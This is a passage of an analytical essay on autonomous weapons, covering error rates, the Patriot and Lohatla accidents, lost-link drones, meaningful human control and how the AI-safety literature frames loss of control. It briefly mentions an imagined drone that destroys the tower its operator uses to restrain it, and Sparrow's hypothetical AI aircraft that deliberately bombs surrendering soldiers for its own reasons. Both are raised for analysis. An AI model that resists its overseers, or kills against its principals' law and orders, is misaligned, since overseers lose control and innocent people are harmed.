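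Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability all matter for classifying a killing. Predictability concerns what the user could have known before launch. Reliability concerns how often the weapon departs from its specification, and so how likely a malfunction is. Explainability lets people work out why the weapon fired, which they need to know before they can call the act machine choice. Traceability lets them trace a decision back to the people and data behind it. Without references to these properties, states have still affirmed that people must control their weapons, but they have endorsed fewer of the properties that would let anyone check that control.

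The United States applies much of this language to itself. Its 2023 directive requires weapons to use technologies that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and the Pentagon's principles for AI include "traceable" and "reliable". Human Rights Watch does not attribute each deletion to a particular state, so its account does not establish that the United States removed terms it requires domestically. But the pattern fits the general US position that such standards belong in national policy, where the government that wrote them can waive or rewrite them.

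The convention's parties met again for their review conference, which ended early on 21 November. They gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, Anews reported. The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", the conference's president explained in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a new rule, and the process may still produce nothing binding by 2028.

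### Flexible rules or a ban on unpredictable weapons

The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to a treaty. American delegates have long argued that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon. A gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles has seconds to fire and little chance of hitting a civilian, while a drone over farmland has more time but flies over far more people. They add that greater autonomy can spare civilians by making attacks more precise. Russia holds that existing humanitarian law is sufficient and that each state should decide how its commanders keep control. Competition is also a motive. The June memorandum accuses America's rivals of using autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight, and a government that believes this will doubt that a treaty would restrain them.

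The point about ships and farmland is valid, but a treaty could accommodate it by setting different limits for different uses. It is a weaker reason for leaving the matter to each government. A state that sets its own standard of acceptable failure also decides whether its weapon met that standard after a farmer dies.

The ICRC wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Its case against unpredictable weapons, according to Anews, is that commanders' duties to protect civilians become difficult to meet when they cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects. This ban would apply before launch, so a commander who could not foresee what a weapon would do should not have launched it, whether a later death resulted from a malfunction or a machine's choice.

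An army can plan around the patrol drone's known error rate, but nobody can tell beforehand which farmer it will mistake for a fighter. The old British doctrine accepted that a system's overall activity could be predictable while its individual actions were not. The ICRC considers a weapon unpredictable if its user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects, which leaves open how much understanding is sufficient. A rule that demanded certainty about each target would forbid almost every weapon with a learned classifier. If a known error rate were enough, the patrol drone could satisfy the rule, and the question would be whether that rate is tolerable above a field where people work every day.

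## How malfunctions and design errors kill

In an autonomous weapon, the sensor and classifier come first, then the engagement logic, which is a set of rules for deciding whether to fire based on the classifier's label, and finally the gun or missile. An error at any step can kill the wrong person, but the weapon can also do so when every step works.

### From the sensor to the shot

A sensor may break, as the patrol drone's camera did. A working sensor may also register something that isn't there, for instance when two radars interfere with each other. The classifier usually has no other source of information, so it labels the false readings along with the true ones.

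The classifier may also have learned the wrong thing. UNIDIR refers to a possibly apocryphal story in which engineers trained a network to recognise tanks in photographs, but it learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead. Such a network would do well in tests as long as the test photographs came from the same days, but its measured error rate would be a poor guide to its performance in other weather.

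The engagement logic may require the target to be inside a certain area, to be approaching, or to have failed to answer a radio challenge. These rules can be too broad, or an operator can leave the system in the wrong mode. The rules also tend to discard uncertainty, because scores of 0.91 and 0.99 produce the same label if both exceed the threshold. Finally, the weapon itself can fail. A gun can swing off its aim, and a missile with its own seeker can home in on something other than its assigned target.

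A component fault, such as a cracked lens, usually affects one weapon at a time, and an inspection may find it. A software fault is in every copy of the program from the day of installation and may have no effect for years. In 1991 a Patriot, an American air defence system, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, and the Scud killed 28 Americans in their barracks. The Register (2004) quotes the government audit that traced the failure to a software problem in the Patriot's weapons control computer. Its tracking calculation became less accurate the longer the computer ran, and it had been running for more than 100 hours. Those soldiers died because a weapon did not fire, so setting a weapon to fire less readily does not necessarily make it safer.

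If an operator can approve or cancel the attack, the display can also lead to error, because the operator sees a symbol and a few numbers rather than the target. If the symbol is wrong, an operator who trusts it will confirm the classifier's mistake, and the record will show that a human checked. The Pentagon's broad definition of failure covers all these faults, but they need different repairs.

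### When nothing is broken

Suppose a weapon scans 10,000 objects in a stretch of countryside, 20 of which are tanks. Its classifier finds 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else, as its specification allows, and the weapon attacks everything flagged. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any weapon that searches for something rare.

The weapon attacks 19 of the 20 tanks, but also about 50 tractors, lorries and buses, or 0.5% of the other 9,980 objects. About 72% of its 69 attacks are therefore on the wrong targets, even though every part works.

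So many of the attacks are wrong because tanks are rare here. If 2,000 of the 10,000 objects were tanks, the same classifier would lead the weapon to attack 1,900 tanks and 40 other objects, and only about 2% of the attacks would be wrong. A manufacturer could truthfully quote either 2% or 72% for the same weapon. A commander cannot work out from the specification alone how many mistakes to expect, because that also depends on what else is in the area.

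As with the patrol drone, a higher threshold means fewer wrong attacks but more missed targets. The table quantifies this trade-off for the original countryside, again using invented rates.

| Threshold | Tanks found | Other objects flagged | Tanks attacked | Tanks missed | Other objects attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 2% | 20 | 0 | 200 | 91% |
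| Original | 95% | 0.5% | 19 | 1 | 50 | 72% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 16 | 4 | 10 | 38% |
| Very high | 50% | 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 1 | 9% |

No setting removes both errors. A better classifier would improve every row, but someone would still have to choose a row.

The table assumes that the weapon classifies each object once. If it did so 100 times and its errors were independent, an innocent object would have a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. Real errors are rarely independent, since a lorry that resembles a tank at noon will probably still resemble one a minute later. Even so, a weapon that patrols all day has many more chances to make an error than it would in a single test.

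### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly aircraft. Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to one enemy missile and noted that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

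*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, reported that American Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The units had 11 engagements in all, so 18% were against their own side. A specification that measured errors per sortie would make the system look very safe, because two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000.

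In automatic mode the Patriot fires unless its operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon as defined here. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls asking an engineer where the logic for this mode came from and learning that it came from Safeguard, a Cold War system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where air traffic is denser and easier to misidentify. Under early guidance, crews were not to use automatic mode, but ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step, and after the 1991 Gulf War the Army came to rely on the mode.

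The first aircraft was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. As it descended, its flight path matched the Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and received no reply. The Patriot's crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men on board the Tornado.

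Britain's board of inquiry found eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). The missile criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply, which the cockpit may not have displayed. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

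Accounts differ on how long they could have waited. The Ministry of Defence says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds. They might have been able to query the track over the radio relay in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

According to the British account, the Patriot did not malfunction. Its software applied the criteria it had been given, and the only component the board thought had failed was in the Tornado. The shootdown resulted mainly from a design error, and the crew had little reason to doubt the misclassification on their display.

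After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before any missile could launch, but the system stayed in automatic mode. Interference between radars then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Once a launcher was ready, the system automatically fired a missile. Its seeker searched for the ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The F/A-18's pilot was killed.

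*Patriot Wars* attributes the track to interference, but in 2007 Hawley had described the same event as a misclassification of the F/A-18. The difference matters for repairs, because better criteria for telling jets from missiles would not have removed a track caused by interference.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. The board also called the Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training. The Army had known about the classification problem from earlier operational tests, but its software upgrades had not fully fixed it, and little of what the tests found reached the crews.

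After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units fired no more missiles in that campaign, and in 2017 the Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot shot. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, repairs to the encrypted IFF mode and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army later revised the software, tested a new command post and taught crews to question the system's labels.

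These changes helped less than one would hope. During a test of the new software in 2006, Hawley and colleagues far too often saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them. The Army mostly ignored these problems in its request to release the software. A decade later, Hawley still thought the training was too short for such a complex job.

### The gun at Lohatla

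On 12 October 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 during an exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. The gun, a twin-barrelled 35mm Oerlikon, was the last in a row of eight placed 20 metres apart. According to the defence minister's statement to parliament (Lekota 2007, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*), the gun stopped firing and technicians repaired it while the others carried on. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left and fired 15 to 20 rounds along the row in under a second.

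The guns were in manual mode during the accident. In this mode the crew aims at a target and clamps the barrels in place, so no software was selecting targets. Although people often cite the accident as a case of a robot that killed its own side, it shows how a powerful automated gun can fail mechanically, or perhaps electronically, and has little to do with errors of judgement by a machine.

The official explanation, from a military board of inquiry, is that a mechanical connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken (Semono, 2008, in *Lekota*). Investigators found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The army withdrew the guns, and the board recommended a redesign.

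Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades for the air defence artillery in the 1990s, suspected the software. Days after the accident, he told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. The crew had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop it from swinging, but it knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon had warned against putting this model under fully automatic control. South Africa automated it anyway, and an arms embargo prevented Oerlikon from helping.

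Engelbrecht (2008) reported in *Software acquitted* that the board and the police had both ruled out software and negligence. Young then raised a different objection, that the gun seemed to have lacked its end-stops, the barriers that keep a gun from turning outside a set arc. This argument is stronger because it does not depend on what made the gun swing. Even if a broken pin made the gun turn, missing end-stops could explain why it was able to turn towards the other crews. In that case the death toll would be partly due to whoever prepared the range.

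Outsiders have had little chance to check the board's findings. The board had finished its report by January 2008, but the government had not published it, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT* shows an opposition party still demanding its release under a later minister and asking about the gun's other safety pins. Accounts differ even on basic facts, with Engelbrecht reporting that the minister described eight shells in two seconds. The sheared pins on other guns are good evidence for a mechanical fault, but the finding that nobody was negligent is harder to accept without the report.

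### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed normal accident theory in 1984, drawing on the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant five years earlier. The theory concerns systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex systems have parts that can affect each other in ways that nobody expected or can see at the time. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next with no slack in which to intervene. Perrow argued that in systems with both properties, small faults will sometimes combine into a serious accident however careful the designers and operators are. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in the long run, even if they are rare.

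The loss of the F/A-18 fits the theory well. Interference, launchers on standby, automatic mode and an ambiguous order were each manageable, and a missile that searches for its own target is normally an advantage. Together they turned an order to prepare into a shot at a real aircraft. The Tornado fits less well, because the Army had already found the classification problem in tests.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, applied the theory to autonomous weapons. He measures a weapon's danger by its damage potential, the harm it could do from the start of a failure until someone corrects it. If a weapon needs approval before each attack, its operator may notice the first mistake and prevent further attacks. An autonomous weapon could go on attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Other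 weapons of the same type would share the flaw, so many could fail at once.

In the tank example, an operator who had to approve each attack might stop after the third bus. Without an operator, the weapon could make all 50 mistakes before anyone looked at the results. Scharre's argument is about how far a failure can spread. He does not claim that people are infallible, and he accepts that automation may do better than they do in normal conditions. The Patriot case suggests a limit to his argument, because an operator who sees only the wrong symbol may approve the third bus too.

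UNIDIR adds that machine learning makes hidden interactions more likely, because even the people who run a trained network cannot fully follow its logic. Nobody can yet prove mathematically how such a network will behave, and weapons have no obvious equivalent to testing self-driving cars over millions of kilometres of road. UNIDIR also warns that backup systems can cause accidents, because they add parts that may interact and because they encourage people to take more risks. The standby order issued after the Tornado was shot down partly illustrates this, since it gave commanders a safeguard that a single ambiguous order could remove. It did not cause the second shootdown, because a ready launcher in automatic mode would have fired at the false track anyway.

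Other researchers, who study high-reliability organisations such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, are more hopeful. These organisations do dangerous work with fewer accidents than one would expect. They worry constantly about failure, train hard, learn from small errors and let people close to a problem respond to surprises. They also duplicate equipment so that the whole system is more reliable than its parts. On this view, the Patriot shootdowns were preventable. The Army had warnings from its own tests and from a paper that Hawley wrote in 1992, yet after the Gulf War it cut training and put less experienced crews in charge.

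I find this persuasive about the Tornado, but it is harder to apply to autonomous weapons. The people in a high-reliability organisation are close enough to the danger to notice when something looks odd, and UNIDIR doubts that their methods carry over to machines that operate largely out of human sight. Some of the methods would carry over, because an army can still inspect its weapons, study every near miss and ground a whole fleet after one accident, as South Africa did with its guns. But none of this helps once an attack has begun. Normal accident theory also has a weakness, because it predicts that accidents will happen but not how often, which a commander would need to know.

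*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that both theories neglect how armies buy software. It traces military accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns, to design decisions made decades earlier, often by contractors who heard too little from the soldiers who would use the system. The Patriot's inheritance from Safeguard supports this. Because such decisions long predate the accident, an inquiry confined to the night of the shooting will tend to blame the crew.

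*AI and Autonomy in War*, by the research organisation CNA, judges the real risk from the commonly discussed dangers to be low, and points out that armed forces use weapons within a larger process for controlling force. That is a fair criticism of anyone who imagines a weapon acting alone. But the Tornado had such a process around it, with flight procedures, IFF checks and rules of engagement, and the process failed in several places on the same night.

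### From error rate to accepted deaths

An error within the specified rate is not a malfunction by the definitions used here. It can reasonably be seen as the result of a decision to accept deaths when someone who could change the threshold, the area or the mission knows both the error rate and roughly how many objects the weapon will scan. A commander who has both figures cannot call the 50 mistaken attacks a surprise, even though nobody could have predicted which 50 objects the weapon would hit.

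The choice of threshold also implies a judgment about how bad those mistakes are compared with letting tanks escape. Moving from the original setting to the high one would spare 40 other objects and let three more tanks escape. An army that refuses to raise the threshold is treating one escaped tank as worse than about 13 mistaken attacks. That might be defensible if the tanks were about to shell a town and most of the other objects were empty sheds, but it would be much harder to defend if those objects were buses. Whether accepting such deaths is wrong is a separate moral question about people's choices, which repairing the weapon wouldn't settle.

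Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a classifier that flags an unarmed person as a threat for reasons its users could not have predicted. The mistake goes no further if a human reviews the footage, but in an autonomous weapon it may lead to an attack. Users who do not know what could fool the classifier cannot keep the weapon away from places where that might happen, so they accept a risk of unknown size. Wood and Rebera think that experienced users with good judgement can manage much of this risk. That seems more plausible for deciding where to send a weapon than for predicting its next mistake.

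Malfunctions can also become accepted risks. The first sheared pin in an Oerlikon gun was a malfunction. Once inspectors had found ten sheared pins in 48 guns, an army that kept firing live ammunition without repairs would have been accepting the risk of another. The Patriot's classification problem had reached a similar point before 2003, but it is hard to identify anyone who decided to accept that risk. Testers recorded the problem, developers put off a full solution, and crews went to war believing that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile. If the specification had stated how many friendly aircraft the Army expected to shoot down in a campaign, someone would at least have had to approve the number.

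## How human control is lost, or given up in advance

People can be in charge of a weapon and still have little control over it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, for example, could have held their fire, but they had little time and a misleading display.

To control a weapon, the responsible people must know what it is doing, be able to change that, and have time to do so before someone is hurt. An operator who watches live video of the drone approaching the farmer cannot help him if the cancel button doesn't work. A working button doesn't help much either if the screen wrongly shows a rifle. In the broken-camera version, the operator met only one of these three conditions in full, although this was not a loss of control.

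The limits people set before launch are also a form of control. A drone that has stopped responding to commands but stays within those limits is still doing roughly what someone decided it should do.

### How each part is lost

A radio link carries reports to the operator and orders to the weapon, and either can fail without the other. In September 2017 the crew of an American Predator, a remotely piloted aircraft, lost the satellite link about 16 hours into a mission and could not restore it. The Air Force still did not know where the aircraft was when it published its findings in January 2019, according to Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019).

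What a weapon does after its link fails depends on what its designers planned for. In February 2009, an electrical failure cut off all communication with another Predator near Balad, in Iraq. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) explains that the aircraft then ran a programmed routine that shut down its engine, and it crashed without hurting anyone. Nobody could command it by then, but people had already decided how such a flight would end. The patrol drone in the lost-recall version was set to do the opposite and carry on with its last orders.

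An enemy can block the link between a weapon and its operator, falsify the information that either receives, or send the weapon its own orders. Operators will usually notice a blocked link. False information may be more dangerous, because an operator who thinks all is well has no reason to use a recall button that still works.

An operator can lose control because there is too little time to act. If the patrol drone's operator needs two seconds to notice an alert, five to study the image and two to decide, and the order takes half a second to arrive, 9.5 of the ten seconds are gone. If a second drone raises an alert in the same ten seconds, the operator can study only one image properly, and the other drone will fire because nobody told it not to. Requiring approval before each shot would not give the operator more time, but the drone would hold its fire when time ran out. Wood and Rebera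 cite high-frequency trading as a process too fast for any human to interrupt. They add that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output, can leave people psychologically unable to intervene even when they have time.

When a weapon leaves its area, people lose the control they exercised by choosing that area. The army may have checked who lives within 300 metres of the road, but not who lives ten kilometres away. The weapon may also fly out of radio range. Wood and Rebera describe an autonomous weapon out of radio range whose mistaken attack nobody could halt once it had begun.

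### Control surrendered by design

Jamming in Ukraine has pushed engineers to build drones that can operate without a link. An Estonian team has developed one that navigates by camera and neural network and can continue its mission when all its radio and satellite-navigation links are jammed, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Other drones are built with no link at all, apparently including the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia.

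Suppose two patrol drones are flying over the same field before dawn. An enemy jams the first. The second has no receiver, because the army wanted a drone that could not be jammed. When the farmers come out to dig, the base wants to recall both drones but cannot, and an observer in the field would see no difference between them.

The two cases differ in what people decided before launch. The army meant to keep the ability to change its mind about the first drone, and an enemy took that ability away. The army gave it up for the second drone when it chose the design. Whoever launched that drone knew, or should have known, that no correction would be possible, so the arrival of the farmers was a risk to weigh before launch. The commander can't blame jamming for the missing recall, because the drone could not have received one even without jamming. This is surrendered control, which is a human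 decision even though the second drone was as unreachable in flight as the first.

An army can have good reasons to leave out the control link. An enemy can jam a link and possibly break in through it, and the takeover of the patrol drone could not have happened in that way without a receiver. But a drone can resist jamming and remain under human control. Russia began using drones guided by fibre-optic cable on a large scale in August 2024, in the Kursk region, according to the Atlantic Council. A cable thinner than fishing line carries video to the operator and commands to the drone, so there is no radio signal to jam, as the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* explains. The cable limits the drone's range and can presumably snap, so it will not suit every mission. Still, an army that leaves out the link has usually chosen to do so when it had other options.

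The line between lost and surrendered control is not always clear. In the lost-recall version, if the army expected jamming when it wrote the rule for what the weapon should do if the link went silent, it had surrendered control in circumstances that were likely to arise.

Armies have also long used weapons they cannot call back, such as artillery shells. But a shell lands soon after firing, at a place someone picked, while a drone without a communications link might search for an hour among whoever happens to be there. Surrendering control matters more the longer the weapon operates afterwards and the more its software decides. China's test is whether anyone can terminate the weapon once it has started, so it would not distinguish the shell from the drone.

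### Tracking and tracing

Many diplomats and campaigners ask for meaningful human control, which means that people have enough influence over a weapon that its actions reflect human decisions and can be traced to them. This requires more than a working link to the weapon. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is "in the loop" but has little influence over what happens.

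Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to say what would count as enough human control. They start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A person under the influence of a potent drug may fail the first test, and a brainwashed person fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and derive one necessary condition from each test.

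The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what would happen if things were different. For example, the system should report children at the target if they are there and report none if there are none, and the weapon's behaviour should change if the commander's reasons for attacking no longer hold. Getting the right answer once is not enough. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The system need not be perfect, but someone has to set a reasonable level of reliability for the task.

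The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving. The same person must meet both parts of the condition. If the programmers know a weapon's weaknesses but regard its use as the commander's problem, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody satisfies the condition, even though nobody intended any misuse.

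This table applies the two conditions to the farmer's death.

| Version | Did the drone track the relevant human reasons? | To whom might its action trace back? |
|---|---|---|
| Broken camera | No; on the blurred image, it treated a spade as a rifle | Whoever cleared the drone to fly after its hard landing |
| Classifier error | Yes, if one mistake in 2,000 is reliable enough; no, if low sun regularly fools the classifier | Whoever accepted the error rate |
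| Takeover | It tracked the enemy's reasons, not the army's | The enemy |
| Lost recall | No; the army's reasons changed before dawn and the drone's behaviour did not | Whoever approved the rule for a silent link |
| Planner | It tracked the facts, but not the reasons for sparing an unarmed man | Possibly whoever approved the objective |
| Commander | Yes, the commander's own reasons | The commander |

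The people named in the last column are only candidates, because each must also have been able to understand the drone and their own responsibility for it. This is most doubtful for the planner, whose drafters never thought about unarmed people.

The drone with the planner was not under meaningful human control, even though nobody had lost control of it in the ordinary sense. A drone without a link might still meet both conditions for meaningful control if a commander who understood its weaknesses sent it out for an hour to attack warships in waters closed to civilian traffic. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that nobody needs to be supervising at the moment of attack, but they disagree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda, who argues that existing NATO targeting procedures are enough to keep such weapons under control. A commander would have to judge how the weapon will behave in that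 place, whether an enemy could tamper with it, whether staff could switch it off and how well its operators are trained, and a procedure can require these judgments without ensuring that the commander is able to make them.

They also discuss a case much like the commander's, in which someone carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon they know cannot comply with the law. They conclude that both conditions are met, because the weapon does what the person deploying it wants. Meaningful control therefore does not guarantee decent behaviour. The case also shows that the tracking condition does not specify whose reasons are relevant. If the law's reasons for protecting farmers count, the commander's drone fails that condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that people may disagree about this, so engineers can't test for tracking until someone has settled which reasons matter.

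### Loss of control in AI safety

People who study the risks of advanced AI also use the term "loss of control", but often mean something else by it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on the subject rarely define control. Their own definition is the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, or to "set and get goals".

On this account, control has four requirements, and the farmer's story includes a failure of each. People must be able to set and change goals, but the base could not do this once jamming had blocked its recall. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and a blurred lens breaks that loop at sensing. They need enough capacity to handle whatever comes up, which an operator with two alerts in ten seconds lacks. The goals of each part of the system must also fit those of the whole. The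 planner's goals did not, and knowledge, time and the ability to intervene would not by themselves have revealed or corrected the mismatch.

In the AI-safety literature that Chin and colleagues review, loss of control usually means that people can no longer constrain a capable AI system, typically one with goals that conflict with theirs. The worst case is an AI takeover. They contrast this with a military definition of control as a commander's authority over part of what subordinate organisations do. When the military loses control of a weapon, the weapon need not have contributed to the loss, since an antenna may have broken, and the problem often ends when the fuel runs out. In the AI-safety sense, the system is commonly the source of the problem, and the loss could be permanent and affect everyone. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone, which destroyed the tower that its operator used to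 restrain it, would count as a loss of control in both senses.

Chin and colleagues use the term more broadly than either group. They argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because disruption alone may stop people from achieving their goals. By this definition, a commander trying to protect a road has lost control of that goal if the road is blown up, even if the commander's drones followed every order. This definition may help in thinking about societies, but it is too broad for classifying a killing.

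Control always belongs to someone in particular and exists at a particular level. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which keeping control at a higher level requires giving some up at a lower one. An army that buys drones without communication links gives up control over each flight so that jamming is less likely to stop the attack. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on which goals the army counts, and the law requires it to count sparing farmers among them.

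### The Reaper and the Fire Scout

On 13 September 2009, an American MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, was on a combat mission over Afghanistan when its crew lost what the Air Force calls positive control. Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* explains this as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. The Reaper was on course to leave Afghan airspace, so a manned aircraft shot it down in a remote northern area, with no reported civilian casualties, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. In Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, a spokesman said the order to fire came only after every attempt to regain control had failed.

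More details emerged the following year from leaked Pentagon documents, summarised in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010). The drone was heading for Tajikistan when an F-15E fighter fired a Sidewinder missile that disabled its engine. Its operator then regained control at the last minute and steered it into a mountainside.

The crew had lost control of the drone, but the Air Force still had some control because it could shoot the drone down. That worked because the drone was flying a steady course and a fighter was available. The Reaper was remotely piloted and not built to select targets, but an autonomous weapon in the same state might have been selecting them until it was shot down.

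The Air Force did not know at the time how or why the crew had lost control, and said a board would investigate. The account based on the leaked documents described the shootdown in detail but gave no cause for the loss of control.

The second case has a better explanation. On 2 August 2010 the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing about 1.4 tonnes, from Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, its operators lost contact. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the helicopter should then have returned to base, but it flew northwest instead, into the restricted airspace around Washington. It came within about 40 miles of the city. According to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*, the operators switched to another ground control station and recovered the helicopter after about 20 minutes without contact, while the aviation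 authorities monitored it.

The lost link did not by itself make this a malfunction, because the Navy had planned for lost links. The helicopter departed from its specification when it failed to turn back. The Navy blamed a "software anomaly", and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) added that an unfortunate action by a user had contributed. At least three things therefore went wrong, and describing the incident only as a lost link would leave out the fault that sent the helicopter towards Washington.

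Because the Navy had identified that fault, it was able to ground the Fire Scouts, restrict how they could operate and write a software correction. Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010) reported that flights were due to resume on 20 September, at Yuma in Arizona rather than near the capital.

Investigators of a Predator that disappeared in 2017 established that its satellite link had failed but lacked the evidence to say why, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM*. "Loss of control" describes the state the aircraft was in. Broken equipment, a software fault, an operator's mistake or an enemy could each have caused it, and each would call for a different response.

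## What it would mean for a weapon to choose

A broken part, a misread image or a lost link can explain a killing without reference to the weapon's goals. In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) devised a case that excludes all three explanations. An artificial intelligence in charge of an aircraft deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, have clearly signalled that they want to surrender, and pose no threat.

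Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft decided to bomb with full knowledge of the situation and the likely consequences, and not because of a targeting error or confusion in its orders. It also had reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it wanted to frighten the soldiers looking on, test its weapons, or avenge robots the enemy had recently destroyed. None of these would justify the act, and a human pilot who did the same would immediately face a war crimes charge.

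Sparrow accepts that the aircraft was presumably not supposed to bomb surrendering soldiers. If its specification prohibited such attacks, the bombing was a malfunction as well as a machine choice. But Sparrow argues that a machine can surprise its programmers without being faulty, so technicians could take the aircraft apart and find everything in working order. A system that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and this possibility is part of what it means to call the system autonomous.

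Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, describes a similar case. A drone with orders to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets bombs surrendering soldiers because it wrongly identifies them as legitimate targets. Himmelreich warns in a note that this is not Sparrow's case. Sparrow's aircraft knew that the soldiers had surrendered and had a motive for killing them, whereas Himmelreich's drone made an identification error, much like the patrol drone that mistook a spade for a rifle. A better classifier would therefore have saved Himmelreich's soldiers but not Sparrow's. The difference matters little for Himmelreich's own argument, which is about how much control commanders have, but it makes his version a poor example of a machine that chooses to kill.

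It is also less clear than it looks how much Sparrow's aircraft chose. Sparrow explains in a note that its reasons might be the result of an algorithm that weighs battlefield factors, which an observer describes as beliefs and desires, as Dennett did with Deep Blue. They need not exist inside the aircraft as anything like thoughts. The note lists objectives that an army might well program: preserve friendly forces, attack enemy morale, gather information about new munitions, and take account of friendly casualties. These match the four motives in the story almost one for one. Even revenge could be a term in a formula that gives extra points for hitting units that have destroyed friendly robots. An army that wrote such a formula and forgot to exclude surrendering soldiers would have made the same design error as the people who wrote the patrol drone's planner.

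### Four senses of "choose"

People who disagree about whether the aircraft chose to kill may have different abilities in mind.

| Sense of "choose" | What the weapon must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting among options | Respond differently to different inputs | The patrol drone's classifier, which leads it to fire at some people and not others |
| Acting for a goal | Find another way to the same result when circumstances change | The planner that killed the farmer to keep the road quiet |
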